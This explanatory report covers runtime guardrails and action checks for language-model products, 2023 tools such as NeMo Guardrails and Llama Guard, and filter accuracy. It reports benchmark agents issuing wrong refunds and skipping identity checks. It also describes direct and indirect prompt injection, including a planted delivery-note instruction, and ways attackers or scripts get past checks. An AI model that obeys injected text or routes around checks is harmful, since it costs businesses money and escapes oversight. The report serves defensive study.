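# Controlling the outputs and decisions of language model products in real time, and why the means were immature in 2023

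## What does it mean to control a language model product while it is running?

A runtime control inspects a running product's inputs, outputs or actions and can change or stop them before they take effect. In a product built on a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, it is meant to stop harmful or false answers, instructions inserted by an outsider, and wrong actions such as a payment to the wrong person. Companies could buy or install the first such tools in 2023, but nobody had yet shown that they worked reliably.

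The products discussed here are internally built, meaning applications that a company develops using its own language model or a hosted one, as opposed to public chatbots that its staff use. The company writes the instructions, connects the databases and is responsible for the results.

### A shop's support assistant

Suppose an online shop puts an assistant on its website that can look up orders and issue refunds. Amazon's cloud business, for example, has added refund processing to the customer service software it sells, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026). Researchers have worked with a simulated version for longer. The retail part of *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for assistants that act through software, has databases of users, products and orders, functions for reading them, and a function that hands the customer to a human. According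 to *CAST* (2026), the retail part has 500 users, 50 products, 1,000 orders and 15 functions, seven of which change records.

The assistant is built around a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at about 3.5 English characters for the company's Claude models, so a complaint of 70 characters comes to about 20 tokens. The prompt is everything the application sends to the model for one response. The system prompt is the part that the application's developer writes in advance and includes every time.

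The shop's system prompt holds some of its policy, meaning the company's written or coded rules about what its product may say and do. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reproduces the policy for τ-bench's retail assistant. The assistant must identify the customer by email address, or by name and zip code, even if the customer offers a user ID. It may help only one customer per conversation. Before it cancels, changes, returns or exchanges anything, it must list the details and get an explicit yes. A model usually follows rules written in a prompt, but nothing in the software forces it to, which is the main reason to want a separate control.

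The model's training did not cover the shop's current return policy, so the application searches the shop's files for the relevant page and copies it into the prompt. The copied page is called a retrieved document.

To do anything beyond writing text, the assistant needs tools, which are functions in other software. A tool call is a structured request from a model that makes other software act, for example by issuing a refund. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* and *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a survey of agent security by Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), both distinguish tools that only fetch information from tools that change something. A mistaken lookup may expose somebody's address, and a mistaken refund costs the shop money.

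An agent is a product in which a model chooses and carries out a series of tool calls towards a goal. The shop's assistant fits this definition because no programmer has fixed the order in which it looks things up and pays. OpenAI's *A business leader's guide to working with agents* has a more ambitious definition, a system that can "plan, decide, and act independently".

### One refund, from message to reply

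A customer writes that the lamp in order 4417 arrived broken and she wants her money back. The application builds a prompt from the system prompt, descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far, the retrieved page on returns, and her message. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens.

The model responds with a tool call containing the name of the lookup function and the order number, 4417. The application runs the lookup, which shows that the lamp cost $60 and arrived six days ago. It adds this result to the prompt and sends the model a second request. The model responds with a message asking the customer to confirm a $60 refund. She says yes, and the model returns another tool call with the name of the refund function, the order number and the amount. The application issues the refund and reports success to the model, which writes the reply that the customer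 sees.

OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes the same loop in five steps: the application sends a request with a list of tools, receives a tool call, runs the code, sends back the result, and receives a final answer or more calls. Until the shop's own code carries out the third step, a refund is only text with a function name in it, and the shop can still decide what to do with that text.

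Checks can sit at six places along this route.

| Checking point | What a check can inspect | What it could do in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's message | The text, before the model receives it | Block a threat, or mask a card number |
| Assembled prompt | Instructions, history and retrieved documents together | Remove a passage from an unapproved source |
| Model's response | Text and tool calls, before the application acts on them | Send a malformed response back for another try |
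| Tool call | The function's name and the values for it | Allow $60, refuse $600, hold anything over $100 for a manager |
| Tool result | Data on its way back into the prompt | Cut out another customer's address |
| Reply | The finished text, before the customer sees it | Correct a false return period, or block an insult |

The Agent Control Specification, an open standard from Microsoft, has these six points, plus one when the agent starts and one when it shuts down. Commercial products may offer fewer. The documentation for Microsoft's Foundry platform lists four points for guardrails, a common trade name for runtime controls. They are user input, output and, as previews, tool call and tool response.

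At any of these points, a check can allow the item, block it, rewrite it, ask a person, or log it and let it pass. Some developers add a retry. In the design of *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a check on a proposed tool call can return corrective feedback so the model can try again. If the retries run out, the check blocks the call permanently and alerts a person, attaching the whole history. Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails* has similar outcomes: allow, block, redact, retry, or defer a tool call for approval.

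Asking a person for approval means the conversation has to pause and resume later. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* illustrates this with a support agent that cancels orders. The application records the cancellation request without executing it and saves the state of the run. Somebody approves or rejects the request, perhaps hours later, and the run resumes from where it stopped. According to the guide, developers can also choose when to check incoming messages. A check can finish before the main model starts, which is safer, or run alongside it, which is faster but means the model may already be working on a request that the check then rejects.

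Most runtime control uses filters or action checks. A filter classifies text going into or coming out of a model and blocks, rewrites or flags it. An action check decides whether a specific action requested by a model may go ahead. Even a good filter cannot replace an action check, because a harmful request can be worded harmlessly. *AgentTrust* (2026) makes this criticism of Llama Guard, a language model trained to sort text into hazard categories. Its verdict on a command that deletes a whole disk will depend on the surrounding text, not on the fact that the deletion is irreversible. Similarly, a refund call for order 4417 contains nothing offensive, but whether it is right depends on who is asking, what she paid, and whether the shop has already refunded her. That information is available to a check only from the shop's records.

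### What runtime control is not

Safety training happens earlier, when a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI adjusts the model itself so that it tends to refuse dangerous requests and follow instructions. *AgentTrust* treats an external check as a complement to this training, because the check catches mistakes that the trained model still makes and requires no retraining. Avoiding retraining matters to a shop that rents its model and may be unable to retrain it. Anthropic, for example, does not currently offer such training through its programming interface for Claude.

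Testing before launch estimates how often things will go wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an organisation require minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a pilot to real use. Such a threshold may keep a bad assistant away from customers, but earlier testing cannot stop an individual mistake, such as a wrong refund, once the assistant is live.

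Log review happens after the product has acted. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) distinguishes checks that decide whether a tool call should proceed, monitors that follow the run, and inspection of the traces afterwards. A reviewer on Monday may find a mistaken payment made on Saturday and perhaps recover the money, but can no longer stop the payment.

Controls on staff use of public chatbots have a different purpose, usually to stop employees from pasting confidential data into another company's service. The employer can block the site or scan what leaves its network, but it does not write the chatbot's system prompt or run its tools, so it cannot use most of the checking points in the table.

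How much a product needs runtime control depends on whether a person checks the model's output before it takes effect. A programmer can read a coding assistant's code before using it. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a customer service chatbot's output is the final action. They add that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts on its own.

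### Three things to control

The assistant can make wrong decisions even when nobody is attacking it and its wording is unobjectionable. The customer's order contained a lamp for $60 and a chair for $120, and the model requests a refund of $180 for both. Errors with money seem to be common. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on simulated airline customer service from τ-bench. They looked for unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, missing identity checks and evasions of policy. Across all the models, wrong charges or refunds were the most frequent violation. The newest models broke the rules much less often, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. The counts are approximate because another language model judged the violations.

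The shop can prevent some of these errors by design. If the application has already identified the order, OpenAI's guide to function calling advises leaving the order number out of the refund function and supplying it in code, so that the model cannot get it wrong.

Exposure to prompt injection is the second thing to control. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* describes it as untrusted text that attempts to override the instructions to the AI. It is direct when a customer types that the rules no longer apply and that every order qualifies for a refund. It is indirect when it arrives in a document, web page or message that the model reads. For example, an attacker might leave an instruction in the delivery note of an order. When an honest employee or customer later asks about that order,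 the lookup copies the note into the prompt, and the model requests a refund that nobody in the conversation wanted. A filter on that person's message would find nothing, because the message is innocent. Filters on the note itself also fail, for reasons that take longer to explain. Kim and colleagues list a related attack that needs no instruction, in which the attacker plants a false value, such as an amount, where the agent will pick it up.

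Harmful behaviour can also appear unpredictably. Language models are non-deterministic, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token, but Anthropic warns that identical inputs may give different outputs even at temperature zero. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. Their consistency score is 1 for a task that always succeeds or always fails and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. The score stayed low for all the models, even those that could often solve the tasks.

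The shop's assistant can therefore state the 30-day return period correctly throughout testing and later tell a customer that she has 90 days. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that chatbots are known to invent answers that sound like policy, and that courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay for them.

### Six tests of a mature control

The fact that a control is on sale is weak evidence that it works. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty mechanisms for governing AI models in use and found that fifteen were based on commercial technology already in production. It concluded that these are ready only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has low or medium capability as an attacker. A shop deciding whether to trust a control therefore needs to know more than whether it exists, and six tests cover most of what it should ask.

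A mature control inspects every route by which a product can cause an effect. A control's coverage is the share of those routes that it inspects. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 routes by which an agent's decision can reach the outside world and works out which of them would be checked under each of eight arrangements, including one with no control. A simple gateway between the agent and its tools checks one route. Permission checks inside the program that runs the agent cover five. Only a control in the core of the operating system could reach nearly all of them, and it would have file names and network addresses but no information about which tool call they belonged to. Five routes are missed by every arrangement outside the core, so combining those arrangements does not cover them.

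Toyoda and colleagues derived most of this by analysis; their experiments tested four of the 15 routes, and the results matched the analysis. In one experiment, two layers of control checked every tool call, but eight other actions, including file writes and direct network connections, took effect unchecked. The finding matters most for agents that can run code. An assistant with a dozen fixed functions has fewer ways around the checks, but if it can also run a script that holds the payment provider's password, the script can move money without going through the check on the refund function. OpenAI also warns of gaps in its own toolkit. When several agents work in a chain, input checks run only for the first agent and output checks only for the one that writes the final answer, so the company advises putting validation next to the tool that has the effect.

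Its error rates on real traffic are known. A control can miss harmful items, and it can also block or flag harmless ones. The share of harmless items it blocks or flags is its false alarm rate. Suppose the shop receives 10,000 messages a day, ten of them attacks. A filter that catches nine of the attacks and has a false alarm rate of 1% will also block about 100 harmless messages, so more than nine in ten of the messages it blocks will be harmless. This problem would not show up in a test set where half the messages are attacks, because nearly all the blocked messages would be attacks.

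Control over a running language model product has to hold against an adversary who adapts. Someone who wants free refunds from a shop's chatbot will try a phrase, see it fail and try another. Kim and colleagues report that such adaptive attacks often get past model-based detectors, while fixed rules take a great deal of human work and generalise badly. A high score against a list of old attacks therefore only measures how well the control works against attackers who don't adapt.

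Every check adds latency, the time between a request and its response, and the total delay must be tolerable. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) checks once, just before the reply, on the grounds that a check after each tool call would noticeably slow the conversation. In the shop, a check at that point could stop a bad reply but not a bad refund, because the payment would already have gone out. But checking each call can be fast. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) cites a median delay of 53 milliseconds for the Open Agent Passport, which tests tool calls against written rules before they run. At that speed, checking four calls would add about a fifth of a second to the customer's wait, while a manager's approval might take an afternoon.

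The company can write its own policy. A ready-made filter may recognise hate speech and threats, but no supplier knows that this shop wants a manager to see refunds over $100. The company has to write its rules carefully, because a control will enforce a badly written rule just as it would a good one. Toyoda and colleagues count an action as checked if it crossed a checkpoint, even though the rule applied there may be wrong.

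A log records what the model requested, which rule applied, what the control decided and what happened next. The shop needs this record to settle disputes with customers and to work out the control's false alarm rate. For sensitive cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises recording both decisions and outcomes, and refusing the action if the review times out. The log can be wrong. Toyoda and colleagues compared a control's log with observations from the operating system, and counted a refusal only if the action had not happened. Detailed logs also take up storage and, as Kim and colleagues note, expose more private data, which for the shop means its customers' names, addresses and complaints.

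## What could a company buy or install in 2023?

On 20 April 2023 Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said that no off-the-shelf tool gave companies "effective content filtering" of their exchanges with hosted language models. Litan said a filter should catch, for example, factual errors, hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up), copyrighted material and confidential information. In the same interview, Gartner's *Why Trust and Security are Essential for the Future of Generative AI* (2023), Litan advised companies that used hosted models without customising them to have people review all the output.

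Two weeks earlier, Gartner had surveyed 150 IT and information security leaders. According to Gartner (2023), 34% were using or implementing "AI application security tools", and 56% were exploring them.

The survey figure and Litan's statement can both be true, because the survey counted tools and Litan was talking about whether any of them worked. A company that had switched on a weak filter, or was still installing one, would count towards the 34%. Gartner's release also did not define the category, and some respondents may have meant scanners for AI-written code, since 57% worried about secrets leaking through such code. Gartner surveyed only organisations that were using, planning or exploring generative AI, so the figure does not apply to companies in general.

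Timing also explains part of the gap. Gartner's respondents answered the survey between 1 and 7 April. Of the nine products described below, only OpenAI's moderation endpoint and an early version of Guardrails AI were public by then. When Gartner published the survey on 18 September, companies could buy or try several filters.

### Tools for staff and tools for a company's own product

Litan said in ITPro's *AI security tools see mounting investment* that organisations were "really worried about" whether they could trust OpenAI, Google or Microsoft with their data. Ordinary security products offered some help with staff use of public chatbots. In an April interview, Litan recommended firewalls to block access to ChatGPT and web gateways to watch for forbidden connections.

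New products for the same purpose soon followed. On 15 May, Cloudflare (2023) announced Cloudflare One for AI, a suite that could count the employees trying AI services and scan outgoing data for patterns such as credit card numbers. Cloudflare's chief executive called its products "guard rails", a term that makers of filters for customer-facing assistants also used. Some tools in the suite did cover software that a company had built itself, such as one that logged requests from the company's ChatGPT plugins.

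A scan of outgoing data would not check what the shop's refund assistant tells a customer. Mark Horvath of Gartner (2023) said in September that AI needed kinds of risk and security management that conventional controls do not provide.

### Nine products for a company's own application

| Product | Date and stage of release | What it inspected |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | August 2022, free to OpenAI's customers | Text, for four kinds of harmful content |
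| Guardrails AI | By March 2023, alpha | The form and quality of a model's output |
| NeMo Guardrails | 25 April, open source | User messages, replies and the course of the conversation |
| Arthur Shield | 4 May, beta for selected customers | Prompts and responses |
| Rebuff | 14 May, alpha | Incoming prompts, and replies that leak a secret word |
| Lakera Guard | Beta in August, launch on 12 October | Questions, retrieved documents and replies |
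| Azure AI Content Safety | 17 October, generally available | Text and images from users or models |
| Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock | 28 November, limited preview | User inputs and model responses |
| Llama Guard | 7 December, openly available model | Inputs and outputs |

OpenAI's endpoint is an online service that receives text from a developer's code and returns a verdict. Its four categories were sexual content, hateful content, violent content and the promotion of self-harm. OpenAI offered it free for text that its own models had generated, but did not support traffic from other companies' models, according to *New and improved content moderation tooling* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). The bigger limitation for the shop is that a false return period fits none of the categories. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* reports that a later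 model was more accurate, especially in languages other than English.

Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety covered hate, violence, self-harm and sexual content, and scored severity from 0 to 7 so that each company could set its own threshold for blocking. *Announcing General Availability of Azure AI Content Safety* (Han, 2023) described a school pilot in South Australia with 1,500 students and 150 teachers. An official there called the filter "a must-have", but the announcement gave no error rates.

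Guardrails AI worked on a different problem, output that other software could not use. A blog repost, *ShreyaR/guardrails* (2023), shows that its package was public by 15 March. In the example on the package page, *Guardrails*, a developer asks a model to explain a bank run and supply a link. The software asks the model again if the explanation is not between 200 and 280 characters long, and removes the link if it does not open. These checks could confirm that a refund amount was a number, but not that the shop owed the customer that amount. Guardrails AI's *0.2.0 release* describes a later version, which added a check in which a second language model validates the output.

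Pienaar and Anver (2023) described Rebuff, an open-source detector for prompt injection with four layers. Simple rules screen the incoming text, a dedicated language model checks it for signs of an attack, and a database search finds similar past attacks. The fourth layer is a canary word, a secret that the software adds to the prompt and that should never appear in a reply. If it does, somebody has probably got the model to reveal its instructions, and the software stores that attack for future comparison.

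Lakera Guard checked for prompt injection, personal data, offensive content and hallucinations. In Lakera's example of indirect prompt injection, an instruction in an internal document makes the model show an employee a malicious link. Lakera Guard could check the employee's question, the document and the model's reply. If it flagged any of them, the developer's code determined what happened next. At the October launch, Lakera (2023) said the product focused on question answering and that support for agents would come in the following months.

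Arthur (2023) called Arthur Shield "the first firewall for large language models". The company said the product would block leaks of personal data, toxic replies, statements likely to be false, and malicious prompts, including those hidden in retrieved web pages. Its chief executive told VentureBeat that customers were eager to launch language model products but "stuck" over problems such as data leakage.

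In 2023, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced a preview of guardrails for Bedrock, its service for hosting models from several companies, in *Safeguard generative AI applications with Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock (Preview)*. A developer could describe a forbidden topic in ordinary English. AWS's *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock helps implement safeguards customized to your use cases* gave the example of a bank that did not want its assistant to give investment advice. The preview also had adjustable filters for hate, insults, sexual content and violence, but the removal of personal data was still "in the works". Customers had to ask AWS for access. An executive at DoiT International, which resells AWS services, told CRN's *AWS' New AI Security 'A Huge Confidence Boost' For GenAI Customer Adoption* that there had been "very little work" on how to deploy such systems across a business with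 confidence.

Llama Guard, which Meta released in Meta's *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023), came too late to help most products built that year.

### How NeMo Guardrails steers a conversation

The chip maker NVIDIA released NeMo Guardrails five days after Litan's interview (SiliconANGLE, *Nvidia open-sources software to add guardrails to AI chatbots*, 2023). The paper *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) describes the software's design and test results in unusual detail. The software sits between the user and the model and applies rules that a developer writes in Colang, a language that mixes English with elements of Python.

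The rules in NeMo Guardrails use canonical forms, which are short paraphrases that many differently worded messages can share. In NVIDIA's launch post, for example, "Hi" and "Hey there!" both become "express greeting". Older chatbot software sorted messages into a fixed list of intents. NeMo Guardrails uses a language model to write the canonical form, so the software can also handle messages that the developer did not anticipate.

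A flow is a sequence of canonical forms and actions that sets out how a conversation should go. If the shop did not want its assistant to give legal advice, its developer could write this:

```
define user ask for legal advice
  "Can I sue you over this lamp?"
  "What would a court say about my refund?"

define flow legal advice
  user ask for legal advice
  bot explain cannot give legal advice
```

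The lines in quotation marks are sample messages for one canonical form. The flow determines the assistant's next step whenever a customer's message matches that form.

Suppose a customer writes that her lawyer thinks the shop owes her double, and asks if that is true. The software finds the five sample messages closest in meaning to hers and puts them into a prompt, along with general instructions, a sample conversation and the current conversation. It sends this prompt in the first call to the model, which should return "ask for legal advice".

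The software then looks for a flow that fits. If the developer has written one, as here, the software takes the next step from it. Otherwise, the model proposes a next step by analogy with existing flows. For example, if a travel application has a flow for booking bus tickets, the model should produce a similar one for flights. The model then writes the reply in a final call, with the chosen step in the prompt. The full sequence takes three calls, and each depends on the one before.

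The toolkit also has ready-made checks that put a yes-or-no question to a language model. For input moderation, the question is whether the user's message would lead a model to break moderation policies. For output moderation, it is whether the reply is legal, ethical and harmless. The user receives the reply only if both the message and the reply pass.

Fact-checking tests whether a retrieved document supports the reply. If the assistant promises 90 days for returns and the shop's page lists 30 days, the reply should fail. When a reply fails under NVIDIA's sample rule, the software deletes it and has the assistant say that it does not know.

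The hallucination check is for questions without a retrieved document. The software asks the model the same question several times, at a high temperature so that the answers vary. It then joins all but one of the answers and asks a model whether the remaining one agrees with them. The idea is that invented details tend to change from one answer to the next. NVIDIA's sample rule applies this check to questions about people and adds a warning to a doubtful answer instead of deleting it.

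### What NVIDIA's tests measured

Rebedea and colleagues tested the moderation checks with two OpenAI models on 200 prompts. Half were harmful prompts from a public Anthropic collection, chosen from those that people had rated most successful at getting bad answers out of a model. The other half were ordinary requests for help. A prompt counted as blocked if the user got no answer, including when the model itself refused.

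| Model | Moderation checks | Harmful prompts blocked | Helpful prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | None | 24% | 0% |
| text-davinci-003 | Input only | 87% | 3% |
| text-davinci-003 | Input and output | 97% | 5% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | None | 93% | 0% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Input and output | Close to 99% | 2% |

The checks made the weaker model much safer. With gpt-3.5-turbo, safety training already stopped most harmful prompts, and the checks stopped about six more out of 100. They also introduced false alarms, blocking two of 100 helpful prompts. With so few prompts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 7%. At 2%, the shop would wrongly block about 200 of its 10,000 daily messages.

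The harmful prompts also predated the toolkit, so their writers had not tried to get around its checks. Outside testers who tried got past its restrictions within hours, according to the Financial Times' *Nvidia's AI software tricked into leaking data* (2023), and NVIDIA described the toolkit as a "starting point".

To test fact-checking, Rebedea and colleagues used questions with source passages and correct answers. They had a language model rewrite some of the answers so that they looked similar but no longer matched the passage. Half the answers in the test were supported and half were not, so guessing would have scored 50%. Both OpenAI models judged about 80% correctly, but an error rate of one in five is high for a check that deletes replies. gpt-3.5-turbo was better at spotting unsupported answers, and text-davinci-003 was better at recognising supported ones.

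The hallucination test had only 20 questions, all with a false premise, such as "When was the undersea city in the Gulf of Mexico founded?" Without the check, text-davinci-003 recognised none of them as unanswerable; with it, 70% were caught. For gpt-3.5-turbo, the check raised the figure from 65% to 95%, although the paper's appendix puts the gain at 25%, a difference of about one question. Because every question was unanswerable, the test could not measure how often the check would wrongly flag a good answer.

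A flow, such as the shop's rule about legal advice, has no effect unless the model first recognises what the user wants, so a customer could get past it just by phrasing a question unusually. Rebedea and colleagues built an application for 77 kinds of banking request and tried 231 messages on it. The best model, text-davinci-003, arrived at the right next step for 84% of them. gpt-3.5-turbo did so for only 45%, because it worded its canonical forms in too many ways, but for 73% once the software accepted near matches. With all the available sample messages, text-davinci-003 identified 77% of the requests correctly, but with only one sample for each kind of request it identified 50%.

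The three-call sequence took about three times as long and cost about three times as much as an ordinary call. Rebedea and colleagues expected cheaper hardware and smaller models to reduce the added time and cost. According to NVIDIA's release notes, version 0.6.0 added an option to do everything in one call.

They also advised developers to combine the toolkit with a model that already had safety training rather than use it alone, where possible, especially for safety. On the project page for version 0.12.0 of *NeMo Guardrails*, NVIDIA still recommended against production use and listed support for agents as "coming soon". On the page for version 0.21.0, NVIDIA dropped the warning but told developers that the built-in checks "may or may not be suitable" for a given product.

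### The 2023 products against the six tests

The products were best at letting a company write its own policy. A company could write flows in NeMo Guardrails, output specifications in Guardrails AI, or a plain English description for AWS. OpenAI was at the other extreme, with four fixed categories. But these products made it easier to write rules about what an assistant may discuss than about what it may do. To require a manager's approval for refunds over $100, the shop would have had to program the check itself, perhaps as a Python function that a NeMo flow could run.

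The available products had poor coverage. They mostly inspected text going into or out of a model, and none of their makers announced a ready-made check on whether a refund issued by an assistant was correct. NVIDIA came closest with the security guardrails described in Cohen's *Right on Track*. These restricted an application to outside services known to be safe, but they would not stop an incorrect refund sent through an approved payment service. AWS let customers apply its guardrails to agents, but the rules in the preview were about topics and offensive content.

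No maker's launch announcement gave error rates on real traffic. OpenAI did publish a paper on its classifiers' performance and a labelled set of web text for testing them, so outsiders could repeat the measurement. Lakera advertised a database of nearly 30 million attack data points, but the size of a database doesn't show how many attacks the product misses or how many innocent messages it blocks.

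There was no good evidence that any of the products could withstand an attacker who adapts. Pienaar and Anver acknowledged that prompt injection had no known complete solution and that skilled attackers might get past Rebuff. Its package page, *Rebuff.ai*, described it as a prototype. Meta's launch material for Llama Guard mentioned prompt injection once and described it incorrectly, as Willison (2023) pointed out in *Announcing Purple Llama*.

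NVIDIA's threefold increase was one of the few published figures for delay. Lakera called its product "lightning-fast" and OpenAI called its endpoint quick, but neither announcement included a time in milliseconds. A single call to a small classifier may well have been fast enough for a chat. The full NeMo sequence would have been harder to accept in a product where customers already waited several seconds for a reply.

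The available logging covered only some failures. AWS connected its guardrails to its monitoring service so that a customer could analyse the inputs and responses that broke a rule, and Microsoft supplied a monitoring dashboard. These records could help the shop count blocked messages, but not wrong refunds.

### Absent or unproven

Litan's statement was accurate at the time, if read with the examples. OpenAI's endpoint already filtered offensive content, but neither it nor the early version of Guardrails AI dealt with factual errors, copyrighted material or confidential information.

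The statement was soon out of date. NeMo Guardrails offered a fact-checking tool within a week, and in early May Arthur offered selected customers a filter for leaks and false statements. From then on, filters existed but were unproven. By the end of the year a company could choose among several, though many were still alpha, beta or preview releases. None of the nine makers advertised a copyright filter at launch.

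Ready-made checks on decisions and actions were nearly absent throughout 2023. A capable developer could write such a check, and some toolkits had a place to put it, but the shop could not buy one that already worked for refunds.

Dong, Mu and colleagues (2024) reached a similar judgement about the open-source tools in *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models*. They ran Llama Guard, NeMo Guardrails and Guardrails AI in their own experiments and concluded that the tools provided only "basic infrastructure". They wrote that nobody had comprehensively studied whether a developer could build a satisfactory control with them.

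## How accurately and how quickly can a filter screen inputs and outputs?

A filter gives a piece of text a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely the text is to break a rule. Whoever runs the filter chooses a threshold, and the software blocks or flags any text that scores above it. Suppose a customer writes to the shop, "Refund me or I'll burn your warehouse down", and the filter returns 0.83. The software would block the message before it reached the assistant if the threshold were 0.5, but would let it through if the threshold were 0.9.

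Meta's Llama Guard is a language model that is prompted to answer "safe" or "unsafe". Before a language model writes a token, it computes a probability for every token it could write next, so the probability of "unsafe" as Llama Guard's first token can serve as the score. Some other filters have a final layer that outputs a score instead of text.

Recall is the share of harmful texts that a filter catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. If the shop receives 100 threats in a month and the filter raises 100 alarms, 80 of them for real threats, recall and precision are both 80%. With a lower threshold, the filter might catch 95 of the threats but raise 190 alarms, so recall would rise to 95% and precision would fall to 50%.

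Plotting precision against recall at every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it is 1 for a perfect filter. For a filter that scores at random, the area is about equal to the share of harmful texts in the test set, so the same area can be good on one test and poor on another. Because the area covers all thresholds, the shop cannot tell from it how many customers the filter would block at the threshold the shop uses. Many newer comparisons instead report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall at a single threshold. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* also reports how much safe content each filter lets through, because F1 does not show whether the errors are misses or false alarms.

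### Llama Guard and the tools before it

Companies that wanted a filter in 2023 could already use tools for moderating online content, such as Google's Perspective API, OpenAI's moderation endpoint and Microsoft's Azure service. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) gave four reasons why these tools did not suit chat assistants.

The tools did not distinguish between users, who mostly ask for help, and assistants, which mostly give it. In an example from the paper, a user asks a safe question about how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant gives an unsafe answer, suggesting that the user steal one from a zoo. Each tool also enforced a policy that developers could not adapt. Companies could use the tools only through an online service, so they could not fine-tune them (train them further on their own examples). Finally, the tools ran on small models, which were less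 capable than the new large ones.

Inan and colleagues started from the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 language model, which has 7 billion parameters. They took prompts from a public Anthropic collection, generated responses with another Llama model, and had Meta's in-house testers label both. They used three quarters of the resulting 13,997 labelled examples for training and the rest for testing.

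The policy is part of Llama Guard's prompt. Meta's version lists six categories, such as criminal planning and self-harm, and describes what is and is not allowed in each. To train the model to apply only the categories in its prompt, Inan and colleagues sometimes deleted the category that an example violated and changed the example's label to "safe". A developer can therefore replace Meta's categories with others without retraining the model.

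They compared the tools by the area under the precision-recall curve.

| Test set | Llama Guard | OpenAI's endpoint | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompts | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| Meta's responses | 0.953 | 0.769 | 0.699 |
| OpenAI's moderation data | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
| ToxicChat, messages to a public chatbot | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

Llama Guard did best on Meta's data, and OpenAI's endpoint did best on OpenAI's. One reason is that each test set is labeled according to its makers' policy. OpenAI's endpoint had no category for illegal weapons, for instance, and scored 0.035 on Meta's prompts about them. Llama Guard's categories, unlike OpenAI's, did not separate hate from calls for violence. Replacing Meta's categories with OpenAI's in Llama Guard's prompt raised its score on OpenAI's data from 0.837 to 0.847, and adding a few examples for each category raised it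 to 0.872.

The share of unsafe texts in a test set also affects the score. About 48% of Meta's labelled prompts were unsafe, while Artificial Analysis puts the toxic share of ToxicChat at roughly 7%, so random scoring would achieve about 0.48 on Meta's prompts and 0.07 on ToxicChat. Llama Guard's 0.626 on ToxicChat is far better than chance, and it is a better guide to how the filter would do on real messages than its 0.945 on Meta's prompts.

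### Why most alarms can be false

Harmful messages are usually much rarer in real traffic than in either test set. Suppose a company receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its filter flags 99% of the harmful messages and 2% of the 999,000 harmless ones. The filter then flags 990 harmful messages and 19,980 harmless ones, so fewer than 5% of the 20,970 flagged messages are harmful.

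In general:

```
precision = recall × harmful share
            ÷ (recall × harmful share + false alarm rate × harmless share)
```

With equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, the same filter would have a precision of 98%.

The formula also shows that lowering the false alarm rate would help more than improving recall. Perfect recall would add ten correct alarms, while a false alarm rate of 0.1% would remove about 19,000 wrong ones and bring precision to just under 50%. If people reviewed the alarms at 30 seconds each, the original filter would give them 175 hours of work, nearly all of it on innocent messages. If the company blocked flagged messages automatically, nearly 20,000 messages from honest customers would go unanswered.

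### Anthropic's filters against weapons advice

Anthropic's researchers have published the most detailed account of reducing false alarms. Their filters have the narrow purpose of keeping the company's models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote a "constitution", a list in ordinary English of permitted and forbidden content. For example, it permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids purifying restricted chemicals. A language model generated training examples for each entry, and the researchers produced more by translating, paraphrasing and disguising them. They then trained one filter for inputs and one for outputs. The permitted entries matter as much as the forbidden ones because they provide examples of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

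The first prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chatbot, which made it useless as a product. For a later version aimed at chemical weapons, Sharma and colleagues expanded the list of permitted content. They also tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on false alarms. On one collection of public conversations, for instance, the filters could add no more than 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate.

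This version stopped over 95% of a large set of automatically generated attacks, compared with 14% for the model's safety training alone. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 conversations. Refusals rose more for questions about chemistry. Running the model with the filter took 23.7% more computation. The same method produced more false alarms, at a rate of about 1.74%, when its constitution covered all four kinds of weapon.

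A year later Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the separate filters with one that reads the answer together with the question. This "exchange classifier" can recognise an answer that looks harmless alone but harmful as a reply to the question. It took 50% more computation to run, and the researchers then redesigned the system twice to reduce this.

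| Design | Computing cost, with the older design as 100 | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then large filter | 27.8 | 0.036% |
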